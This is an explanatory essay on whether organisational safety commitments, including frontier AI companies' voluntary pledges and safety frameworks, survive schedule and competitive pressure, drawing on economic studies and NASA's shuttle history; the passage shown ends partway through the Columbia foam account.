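# Whether safety commitments last under schedule and competitive pressure, and how annual reports and independent oversight can sustain them

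## What a safety commitment is, and what works against it

A safety commitment is a stated promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety, even when keeping it takes more time or money. Organisations that run dangerous technology routinely make such promises. A space agency promises not to launch until its engineers agree that the vehicle is sound, an oil company to keep up its maintenance, and an aircraft maker to test a new control system before airlines fly it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made similar promises about their models.

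The important part of the definition is "even when". A promise to test a product matters when the test will delay a launch, or when a rival has already released something similar. When there is plenty of time, testing is ordinary good practice and nobody needs to promise it. Under pressure, the people who made the promise are usually also the people who decide whether to keep it. Anyone who relies on a safety commitment, such as a regulator, an employee or a member of the public, therefore needs to ask whether such promises last and what makes them last longer.

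### The promises of AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven such companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publishing a report on each significant new release. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended them to stay in effect until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia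 and Palantir, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted at the outset that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

The next round came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework were to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models and for what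 it will do when they become dangerous. Four more companies signed later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Of the other eight signatories, six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

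### Four kinds of promise

Safety commitments differ in what they require an organisation to give up, so they also differ in how an outsider can tell whether it has kept them.

A promise of resources sets aside staff, money or computing power for safety work. The Seoul signatories promised to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their frameworks, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise, because nobody knows how much is sufficient. A promise to assign a tenth of a company's research staff could be checked, but only by someone with access to the payroll.

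A procedural promise commits an organisation to taking one step before another. For example, the 2023 White House commitments include testing models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Outsiders can often find out whether a test took place, but it is much harder for them to tell whether it was any good. The text does not specify how long testing must last or what result should stop a release.

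Promises of restraint can cost a company more than other promises, because it may have to give up a product. In Seoul, the signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Under the frameworks, the developer first describes a dangerous capability, then tests each new model for it. One example in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If a model has the capability, the developer must put specified safeguards in place, and it must stop if they are not ready. A promise to stop in these circumstances is called a pause commitment.

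A safety commitment may require a company to stop deploying a model, stop developing it, or both. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The difference matters because a company can hold back a finished model and still train the next one. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

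The fourth kind of commitment is a promise of disclosure. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a report, but it is harder to check whether the report is complete. Under the 2023 White House commitments, companies were to publish the important limitations of each significant new model and the safety evaluations they had run on it. The Seoul text lets companies withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and it appoints no outsider to judge whether either exception applies. A year after the White House commitments, Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that outsiders didn't know the results of the companies' red-teaming or what the companies were testing for.

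All of these promises began as voluntary, but some no longer are. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the fine at up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but adds that the law leaves unclear what a violation is. Such a law makes promises harder to ignore, but it also gives companies a legal reason to promise less.

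### Schedule pressure and competitive pressure

Schedule pressure is the push to meet a deadline, which makes tests, repairs and objections look like delays. It affects safety work most because that work tends to come last. When design and construction overrun but the launch date doesn't move, testing loses the time. An engineer who then asks for another week to test is holding up everyone else. NASA, BP and Boeing were all under schedule pressure before their best-known accidents.

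OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an example from AI. Transformer, relaying a Washington Post report, wrote that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of the model in a week, and quoted a whistleblower who said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. This is one insider's account at second hand, so it isn't enough to judge how good the tests were. But it does illustrate a weakness in promises to follow a procedure, since OpenAI had promised to test without specifying for how long, and a week of testing was enough to keep that promise.

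Competitive pressure is the push to match rivals in speed, price or performance. A company with no fixed launch date may still hurry because a rival is about to release a similar product. Unlike schedule pressure, competitive pressure also gives a careful developer an argument for continuing. If the careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the dangerous model arrives anyway, and the careful developer loses its influence over how people build and use it. Some developers have written this reasoning into their policies as a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a commitment if rivals do not observe a similar one.

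The argument has some merit, but it causes a problem when every company adopts it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken standards across companies. Suppose one company releases a model with a dangerous capability. A second company can now say, correctly, that its own similar model adds little to the existing danger, and release it too. The first company's next model then seems to add little risk compared with the second's. Each release can be defended by comparison with the last, but nobody has asked whether the total risk is acceptable. AI companies' calls for restraint in 2026 had a related problem, because no company offered to pause first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a non-profit, Anthropic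 and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other well-resourced developers in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

### Four forms of erosion

Erosion is the gradual weakening of a commitment by rewording, exceptions, underfunding or neglect. These differ mainly in how much an outsider can see.

Open withdrawal is the most visible way for a safety commitment to end. The organisation announces that it is dropping the commitment and usually gives a reason. Critics can then dispute the reason, employees can resign in protest, and customers or regulators can draw their own conclusions.

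A company can weaken a commitment without removing it by changing "will" to "may", or by replacing a number with "as appropriate". Such changes are easy to miss when a policy is revised frequently, and AI companies revise often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Revision does not prove that a commitment has weakened, since frameworks must change to remain useful as tests improve and new dangers appear. The Seoul signatories expected their approaches to evolve and promised to publish their reasons when that happened. However, Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker or less specific between versions without clear justification. They also point out that without a log of changes, an outside reader cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.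 California law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

Repeated exceptions weaken a safety commitment without any change to its text. A manager waives a rule once for a good reason, and nothing bad happens. The next time, a slightly weaker reason is enough. After enough waivers, the organisation routinely works around the rule, even though it is still in the manual. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a closely related process, in which people come to accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused an accident. Outsiders seldom see exceptions accumulate because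 the waivers are kept in internal files.

A company can also keep a promise in its written policy without providing the money or people to carry it out. It may still have a testing team, but with half the staff it needs, or it may continue its inspection programme while overdue repairs accumulate. Nobody has decided to break the promise, and a manager could truthfully say that the policy is unchanged. This is probably the hardest of the four forms to detect by reading documents, because the evidence is in budgets, staffing and backlogs.

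### Annual reports and independent oversight

An annual safety report is a public account, in a fixed format, of what an organisation promised, what it did and what went wrong. The fixed format lets readers compare years and see when a promise has changed or a figure has been dropped. The report can use process indicators, which measure safety work, such as overdue repairs, rather than accidents. When a technology's accidents are rare but very large, a year without one is weak evidence of safety, but a growing repair backlog gives warning early enough to act on.

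The documents California requires of AI developers do only part of this job. A framework contains the developer's promises. The developer must review it every year, but the review updates the promises without explaining how the developer kept the old ones. A transparency report accompanies the release of a particular model, so its timing and subject depend on the company's product releases.

Somebody also needs to check the reports that an organisation writes about itself. Independent oversight is scrutiny by people whose pay, careers and access do not depend on the approval of those they examine. Companies and governments use the word "oversight" for several arrangements that vary widely in how independent they are.

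A company's own staff carry out internal review. They know the systems best and can look at almost anything, so their review can be valuable, but it is not independent because they work for the people whose decisions they question. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example, and the Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to stop its leadership from being able to overrule the group. Many companies do not promise even internal review. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks a zero for involving internal auditors, though they scored only what companies had written down, and some may do more than their frameworks show.

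A paid auditor is an outsider who stakes a professional reputation on the findings, but the company being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Illinois became the first American state to require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, dates the start of the audits to 2028. Legislators in California and New York included mandatory outside evaluation in earlier versions of their bills but removed it before the governors signed them, according to CSIS.

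An industry body lets companies in the same business set standards for one another and share what they learn. Under the White House commitments, signatories agreed to establish or join such a forum. An industry body's staff may understand the technology better than any government inspector, and its members have a selfish reason to care about the worst performer among them, because that company's accident could lead to regulation of them all. But the members also fund the body and can agree to set weak standards.

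A state regulator's authority comes from law, so it does not need the company's consent. California's current rules are modest, though. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report or makes materially false statements about its compliance. Under these rules, the state depends on what developers choose to put in their summaries. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go much further. Random Length News' *California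 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set the baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are still proposals, and two years earlier Newsom vetoed a bill that included a shutdown requirement, one of its most controversial provisions.

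## Why short budgets and competition wear commitments down

Sceptics expect safety commitments to weaken over time, even when managers sincerely want to keep them, partly because the costs of safety are easier to see than the benefits. A safety measure costs a known amount, which one department pays this year. The benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, at some unknown date and perhaps to people outside the organisation, so no manager can point to it in a budget meeting. Total safety spending may also be unclear. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, note that companies do not generally track this spending, so a company can make many small cuts without anyone adding them up.

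### The arithmetic of a rare accident

Suppose a chemical company spends $20 million a year on a safety step, such as closing its plant for an extra inspection. The step cuts the chance of a major accident in any year from 1% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the company $2 billion and society as a whole $20 billion, including the company's loss.

The yearly value of the step is the risk it removes multiplied by the loss it might prevent. For the company, that is 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million. For society, it is 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million. The step costs the company $20 million, which is more than its value to the company but less than its value to society. A manager who judges the risk correctly but cares only about the company's money would therefore cut the step.

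The manager will then probably seem to have been right. The chance of ten years without an accident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, after the cut, and would have been about 95% if the company had kept the step. Ten years without an accident are therefore almost no evidence about whether the step was necessary, but by then the company has saved $200 million. A manager who stays for three years has a 97% chance of leaving before an accident happens. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, quotes the sociologist John Downer on this mismatch. Managers stay in their posts for a few years and investors look at quarterly earnings, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

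The result depends on how much of the damage the company has to pay for. If an accident cost it $4 billion instead of $2 billion, the step would break even.

A serious accident can ruin a company, which gives its owners a reason to prevent one, but they can lose no more than the company is worth. If a safety step cuts the yearly chance of a ruinous accident by half a percentage point, it is worth $50 million a year to the owners of a $10 billion company. It is worth only $2.5 million a year to the owners of a $500 million company, however much damage the accident would do. Economists call a company that could not pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". In 2025 Trout estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each absorb a $20 billion liability, but that many AI start-ups could not.

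Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which either low profits or an accident can make a company insolvent. When an accident is the greater threat, the company may take even more care than is worthwhile for society. When low profits are the greater threat, it takes too little care, because spending on safety reduces its profits further. Fear of insolvency therefore encourages safety best at profitable companies with a long future to lose, and does so poorly at companies that are running out of money. Trout thinks that many AI start-ups are more afraid of falling behind their rivals than of a rare accident.

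Insurance can help with the manager's short horizon by turning a remote loss into a yearly premium. If the insurer can check that the chemical company is carrying out the step, a fair premium for the $2 billion loss would be $20 million without the step and $10 million with it. The $10 million saving now appears in this year's accounts, but it is still only half the step's $20 million cost, because insurance brings the company's loss forward without making it larger.

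Suppose instead that the law made the company liable for the whole $20 billion and required it to insure that amount. The step would then cut the fair premium from $200 million to $100 million, so the company would want to keep the step. Insurance therefore works well when the law makes a company pay for most of the harm, the insurer can observe how careful the company is, and someone will sell the cover. All of these conditions are harder to meet for catastrophes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, says the most cover any firm can buy commercially is about $20 billion, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A company that would go bankrupt anyway also has little reason to buy cover for damage it would never pay for, so Trout argues for making insurance compulsory. He cites research on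 environmental damage in which compulsory cover improved outcomes. Insurers can be short-sighted too, since an underwriter can get credit for new business today and leave the losses to a successor.

### What competition adds

So far the company has had no rivals. Now suppose two AI developers have each promised to test every new model for three months before releasing it. Their profits in the table are invented.

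| | Developer B keeps the promise | Developer B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A keeps the promise | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
| Developer A drops it | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If two developers, A and B, have made the same safety promise and only one drops it, that developer releases first and takes most of the market. If both drop it, neither gains a lead, and accidents and public distrust reduce what each earns. If B keeps the promise, A earns 10 by dropping it and 8 by keeping it. If B drops the promise, A earns 5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. A earns 2 more by dropping the promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had kept it.

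Economists call this a collective action problem. Felstead (2025) uses the idea in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* to explain why AI companies that have publicly committed to safety might still race to the bottom on safety. Both developers in the example could sincerely prefer that they each test for three months, and neither has to be reckless or dishonest for the problem to arise.

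The incentives change if a developer risks being caught and losing something for breaking the promise. Let q be the probability that someone detects the breach, and p the developer's loss if they do. Breaking the promise then earns, on average, q times p less than before. Since breaking it was worth an extra 2, keeping it becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once q times p exceeds 2. If outsiders detect one breach in ten, the loss must exceed 20, twice the most a developer can earn. If they detect eight in ten, a loss just above 2.5 is enough.

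Reports and independent oversight raise q, while the law, customers and reputation raise p. Because the two are multiplied, they deter a breach only if someone can discover it and the company then suffers consequences. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) describes the same incentives in aviation, where an airline's compliance with federal safety standards depends on the cost of complying, the chance that inspectors will detect a violation and the penalty. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for an AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue, so any serious deterrent there would have to come mostly from customers, investors or bad publicity.

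The game is too pessimistic in one respect, because real companies compete repeatedly. Suppose each developer keeps its promise as long as the other does, and drops it for good after a breach. Breaking the promise then earns a developer 10 this year and 5 in every later year, compared with 8 every year for keeping it. Keeping it is therefore better for any developer that values next year's profit at more than 40% of this year's, a threshold most established companies would easily meet. But the arrangement fails if a developer can hide a breach or thinks there will be no next round. Trout argues that the leaders of AI companies appear to believe that winning the race to human-level AI will settle the fate of humanity. The prospect of later retaliation would do little to stop someone who believes that from breaking a promise to win.

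Developers could also make an agreement and hold each other to it. Felstead lists several forms this could take, including joint testing, sharing incident reports and a coordinated pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint pause may look like such an agreement. Felstead argues that the possibility of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if a court would have sided with them. He wants lawmakers and regulators to clarify what is allowed.

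Defenders of markets argue that companies can profit from caution because customers will pay for safety, but this depends on who gets hurt and whether buyers can judge the product. Chatbots that state false information as fact annoy the people who pay for them, and Trout expects a developer that solves this problem to gain a substantial advantage over its rivals. A developer that reduces the chance of a rare catastrophe gets no such reward, because most of the victims would be strangers and customers wouldn't notice the improvement.

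Customers may be unable to compare the safety of products, even when they would be the ones harmed. Savage, an economist, calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, yet finds that airlines rarely compete on it openly. He argues that in a well-functioning market airlines would profit from offering different levels of safety, but market failures lead mainstream carriers to offer similar levels. Trout also reviews theoretical work suggesting that a company's reputation does less to keep its products safe as competition increases. Customers therefore do most to protect a safety commitment when failures are frequent, easy to see and harmful to the buyer.

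### Drift without a decision

The chemical company's manager and the two developers all decide to give up a safety measure, but in many organisations safety declines without anyone deciding that it should. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, sets out his influential model of how this happens.

Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation loses so much money that it fails; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Managers keep pushing for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure, and staff keep looking for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but they have to continue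 for as long as the pressures do.

A department learns every month whether it has overspent, and its staff know when they are exhausted, but they may not find out where the boundary of safe operation lies until they have crossed it. Extra layers of protection can make that boundary even harder to see. For example, a maintenance crew might skip its second check of a valve because the control room has an alarm, while the operators have switched off the alarm because it often sounds for no reason and they trust the crew to check the valve twice. Each change saves effort, seems reasonable and has no immediate consequences, but together they remove both protections without anyone having decided to run the plant that way.

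Rasmussen doubted that managers could solve the problem by telling people to follow the manual more strictly, since the pressures that led them away from it would remain. He wanted organisations to make the boundary visible and teach their staff to recognise when they are close to it. Process indicators, such as a count of overdue repairs, can help staff do this. The model is limited as evidence because Rasmussen developed it partly by looking back at disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion, and it doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift or whether a determined one can avoid drifting.

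Diane Vaughan's normalisation of deviance explains why people inside an organisation may not notice the drift. The process Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) usually begins when engineers discover that a part is behaving in a way its designers did not intend. They investigate, conclude that there is still a margin of safety, and formally accept the fault. The system then works, so when the same fault appears again, it is within past experience and causes less concern. Only a more serious fault now seems to need discussion, and if the system survives that, the more serious fault becomes normal too.

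A series of successes is much weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose engineers think a fault is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% risk of disaster on each flight. Twenty safe flights should raise their confidence that it is harmless from 50% to only about 55%, because even with the dangerous fault, there would be an 82% chance that all twenty flights were safe.

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's procedures, and that the procedures themselves led to the decision to accept the fault. She rejected the idea that the managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule. If she is right, punishment has limited power to prevent this kind of erosion, because even a larger penalty mainly deters people who know they are breaking a promise. People who believe they are keeping their promise need a written record of the original standard,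 and someone who took no part in the earlier decisions to compare it with current practice.

### What happens when money is short

If the sceptics are right, safety should get worse when organisations are under financial pressure. Economists have tested this with data on airlines and workplaces, where accidents are common enough to analyse statistically. They seldom know what a company had promised, so they measure how safe it is rather than whether it kept its commitments.

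Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating profit margin in the previous year, to reduce the risk of mistaking financial losses caused by an accident for a cause of it. She also controlled for each airline's flight length, experience and share of international flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures.

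On its own, this estimate is fairly uncertain and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link could also exist because good managers are better at both making money and running a safe airline. To test this, Rose compared each airline with its own average over the period. The link became stronger, so differences in management quality between airlines are an unlikely explanation.

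The link was strongest among the smaller carriers in the sample. Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the largest, though the accident data were too sparse to prove that the groups differed. The contrast was sharper in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents among small carriers, while higher profits went with more reported incidents among large ones, which may partly reflect differences in how airlines report them. Rose suggests, as one explanation, that federal inspectors watch the largest airlines more closely and leave them less freedom to cut safety spending. If so, outside oversight can counter the financial pressure that her results show.

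Cohn and Wardlaw found a similar pattern across many industries. They matched injury records from an annual US government survey of workplaces with the owners' financial accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, measured against the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. They report that these effects are larger than existing estimates of the drop in injuries from workplace inspections that end in a penalty.

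Debt could still be a sign of some other problem, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared workplaces at the affected companies with similar workplaces elsewhere. Broadly, injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies that already had a lot of debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered injury rates by roughly 8% to 12%. Some hidden difference between the companies could explain any one of these results, but hidden differences are unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three.

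Injuries also seem to cost shareholders money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. They suggest that a company short of cash may still cut safety spending that would be profitable in the long run, because the spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure.

Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace injuries and illnesses increase after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control. It attributes the increase to the cost-cutting that creditors impose.

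An earlier study, by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe in 2003, found instead that companies with more debt had fewer violations of federal workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that violations are not the same as injuries, since a company can save money in ways that make work more dangerous without breaking a rule. Anyone who judges a safety commitment by counting violations could miss such cost-cutting.

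### Targets and booms

Listed companies with enough money can still neglect safety, because their managers are under pressure to meet financial analysts' profit forecasts. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a quarterly profit forecast by one cent per share.

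Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The idea is that a company that barely reaches its target has often had to strain to do so. According to a summary on the blog Metroforensics (2017), the data covered 35,350 yearly records of individual workplaces from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat its forecast. Magelssen (2017), reporting on the research for Phys.org, puts the difference at roughly 12%.

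If bad management caused both injuries and poor profits, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries, but they did not. Caskey and Ozel also found that the higher injury rates went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which suggests how managers met their forecasts. However, the sample left out regulated industries, which include many of the most hazardous ones. Most workplace injuries are also minor compared with a refinery explosion, so the study is better evidence about how managers behave under pressure than about the risk of a catastrophe.

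BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports a similar effect in Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal, and became 7% less likely for every 10% by which results differed from the goal in either direction. This partly conflicts with Rose's finding that lower profits went with more accidents, since Madsen found that airlines were also safer when they were doing much worse than in the recent past. Both studies found a connection between finances and safety, but they cover different periods and different groups of airlines.

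Evidence from mining helps separate the effects of too little money from those of too little time. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examined how safety in American metal mines changed with world metal prices. A higher price gives a mine more money to spend on safety, but it also makes each hour of lost production more expensive. Injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially when prices went up. When mines received extra cash without any change in the value of their output, injuries fell. So a lack of money does harm safety, but during booms the pressure to produce outweighed the benefit of the extra money. The same probably applies to AI companies, which have raised enormous sums while competing to release models first. They can afford to keep their safety commitments, but each week of testing also costs them more.

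Outside attention may counteract some of this. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies followed by more financial analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts therefore seem to have opposite effects, since their forecasts put managers under pressure but their questions make neglect harder to hide. The finding is a correlation, and analysts may simply prefer to follow well-run companies. But the link was strongest at companies with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members, where fewer other people look out for workers.

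## Commitments that lapsed at NASA, BP and Boeing

Accident investigators can demand an organisation's documents, so, unlike the economists, they usually know what it had promised. NASA, BP and Boeing each made promises after a serious accident and later had another. Investigators have described in detail what happened in between.

### What NASA promised after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton-Thiokol, had seen trouble with these seals on earlier flights and had come to tolerate it, the process Vaughan called normalisation of deviance. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) was surprised that no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many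 hours of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and the team that made key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative.

The Rogers Commission therefore recommended a new safety office at NASA headquarters with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, enough staff to do the work, and independence from the programmes it watched. The commission also told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources. According to NASA, President Reagan gave the agency 30 days to report how and when it would carry out the recommendations, including milestones for measuring progress.

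NASA did much of what the commission asked. It redesigned the booster joint and grounded the fleet for 32 months. It moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, and it promised a shuttle safety panel by 1 September 1986. According to NASA's account at the time, it also created the safety office under George Rodney, who came from the aerospace company Martin Marietta and reported directly to the head of the agency.

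But Rodney's office never received direct authority over safety, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who answered to the centre's director and got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation and suggested funding safety work centrally, which NASA had not done by 2003.

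Anyone checking NASA's progress against a list of recommendations would have found a safety office with a head of the right rank, but would have missed its shortcomings unless they also asked who paid the safety engineers and whether those engineers could stop a launch.

### Fewer people and a fixed date

In 1991, less than three years after shuttle flights resumed, NASA set out to cut the shuttle budget by 3% to 5% a year for five years, partly because of a feeling that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for the space programme, but NASA chose to keep all its projects and run them more cheaply. When the International Space Station went over budget, the White House made NASA cover the overrun from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. Over about a decade, the shuttle budget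 lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

A 1995 review led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, gave the cuts a technical justification. Kraft's team called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less supervision from NASA. The agency then handed most shuttle operations to one contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor had to meet safety conditions to earn performance fees, but it also kept 35% of any savings it made. NASA cut mandatory inspections by more than half.

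In 1996 NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from headquarters back to Houston, reversing a reform it had made after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that the change was a safety issue because the post-Challenger arrangement had worked for ten years without a mishap. He resigned when he lost the argument. NASA went ahead even though the reversal was open and his resignation was public.

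The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no straightforward answer to whether the budget had threatened safety, and cited a 1994 analysis that called the early cuts a healthy tightening. It also found no evidence that hiring a single main contractor had by itself made flights riskier. But it objected that the programme had come to operate "too close to too many margins", with little to spare when something went wrong.

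In 2001 the space station was $4 billion over its projected budget, and the White House and Congress effectively put NASA on probation. The agency had to show that it could deliver a station section called Node 2 on time, with a launch date of 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers set it, but by the late summer of 2002 technical faults and other delays had used up the slack, and meeting it would have required ten flights in less than 16 months.

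NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Each month the shuttle and station programme managers briefed the agency's head, Sean O'Keefe, and typically more than half of their slides were about the margin left in the schedule. To regain lost days, they planned work over the winter holidays, approved a third daily shift, and cut back some tests that they had earlier called requirements. Senior managers told investigators that there was no undue pressure, but staff said there was, and the Board agreed with the staff. The Rogers Commission had told NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support, but by 2002 NASA was looking for resources to meet a deadline.

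### How NASA came to accept the foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. The largest pieces came from a wedge of foam near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank. NASA had film or photographs of only some launches, and the Board later estimated that this wedge had lost foam on about one flight in ten.

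In 1988 debris from a booster rocket struck Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found a heat-resistant tile missing. A thick aluminium plate beneath the tile may have prevented the heat of re-entry from burning through. Investigators recommended better records of tile damage and design changes to remove the sources of debris.

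NASA had a formal category for unexpected problems in flight, the "in-flight anomaly", and it had put every known loss of foam from the wedge in that category. At first it resolved foam and debris anomalies before the next launch. In 1992 it began to launch with such an anomaly unresolved. Over the years, managers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights.

In October 2002 a piece of the wedge came off during an Atlantis launch and gouged one of the boosters. The photographic analysts recommended recording the event as an in-flight anomaly, but managers gave it a lower status and asked for a report by 5 December, after the next launch, which was due on 10 November. They later postponed the report until after Columbia's flight as well.

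Before the November launch, the manager of the tank project assured a review meeting that the tank was safe to fly "with no new concerns". He wrongly said that the design of the wedge had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated that the foam had a 99% chance of staying on, but its calculation left out several known losses. Linda Ham, a senior manager who attended the meeting, did not object. During the Columbia mission a few weeks later, she called the reasoning "lousy".

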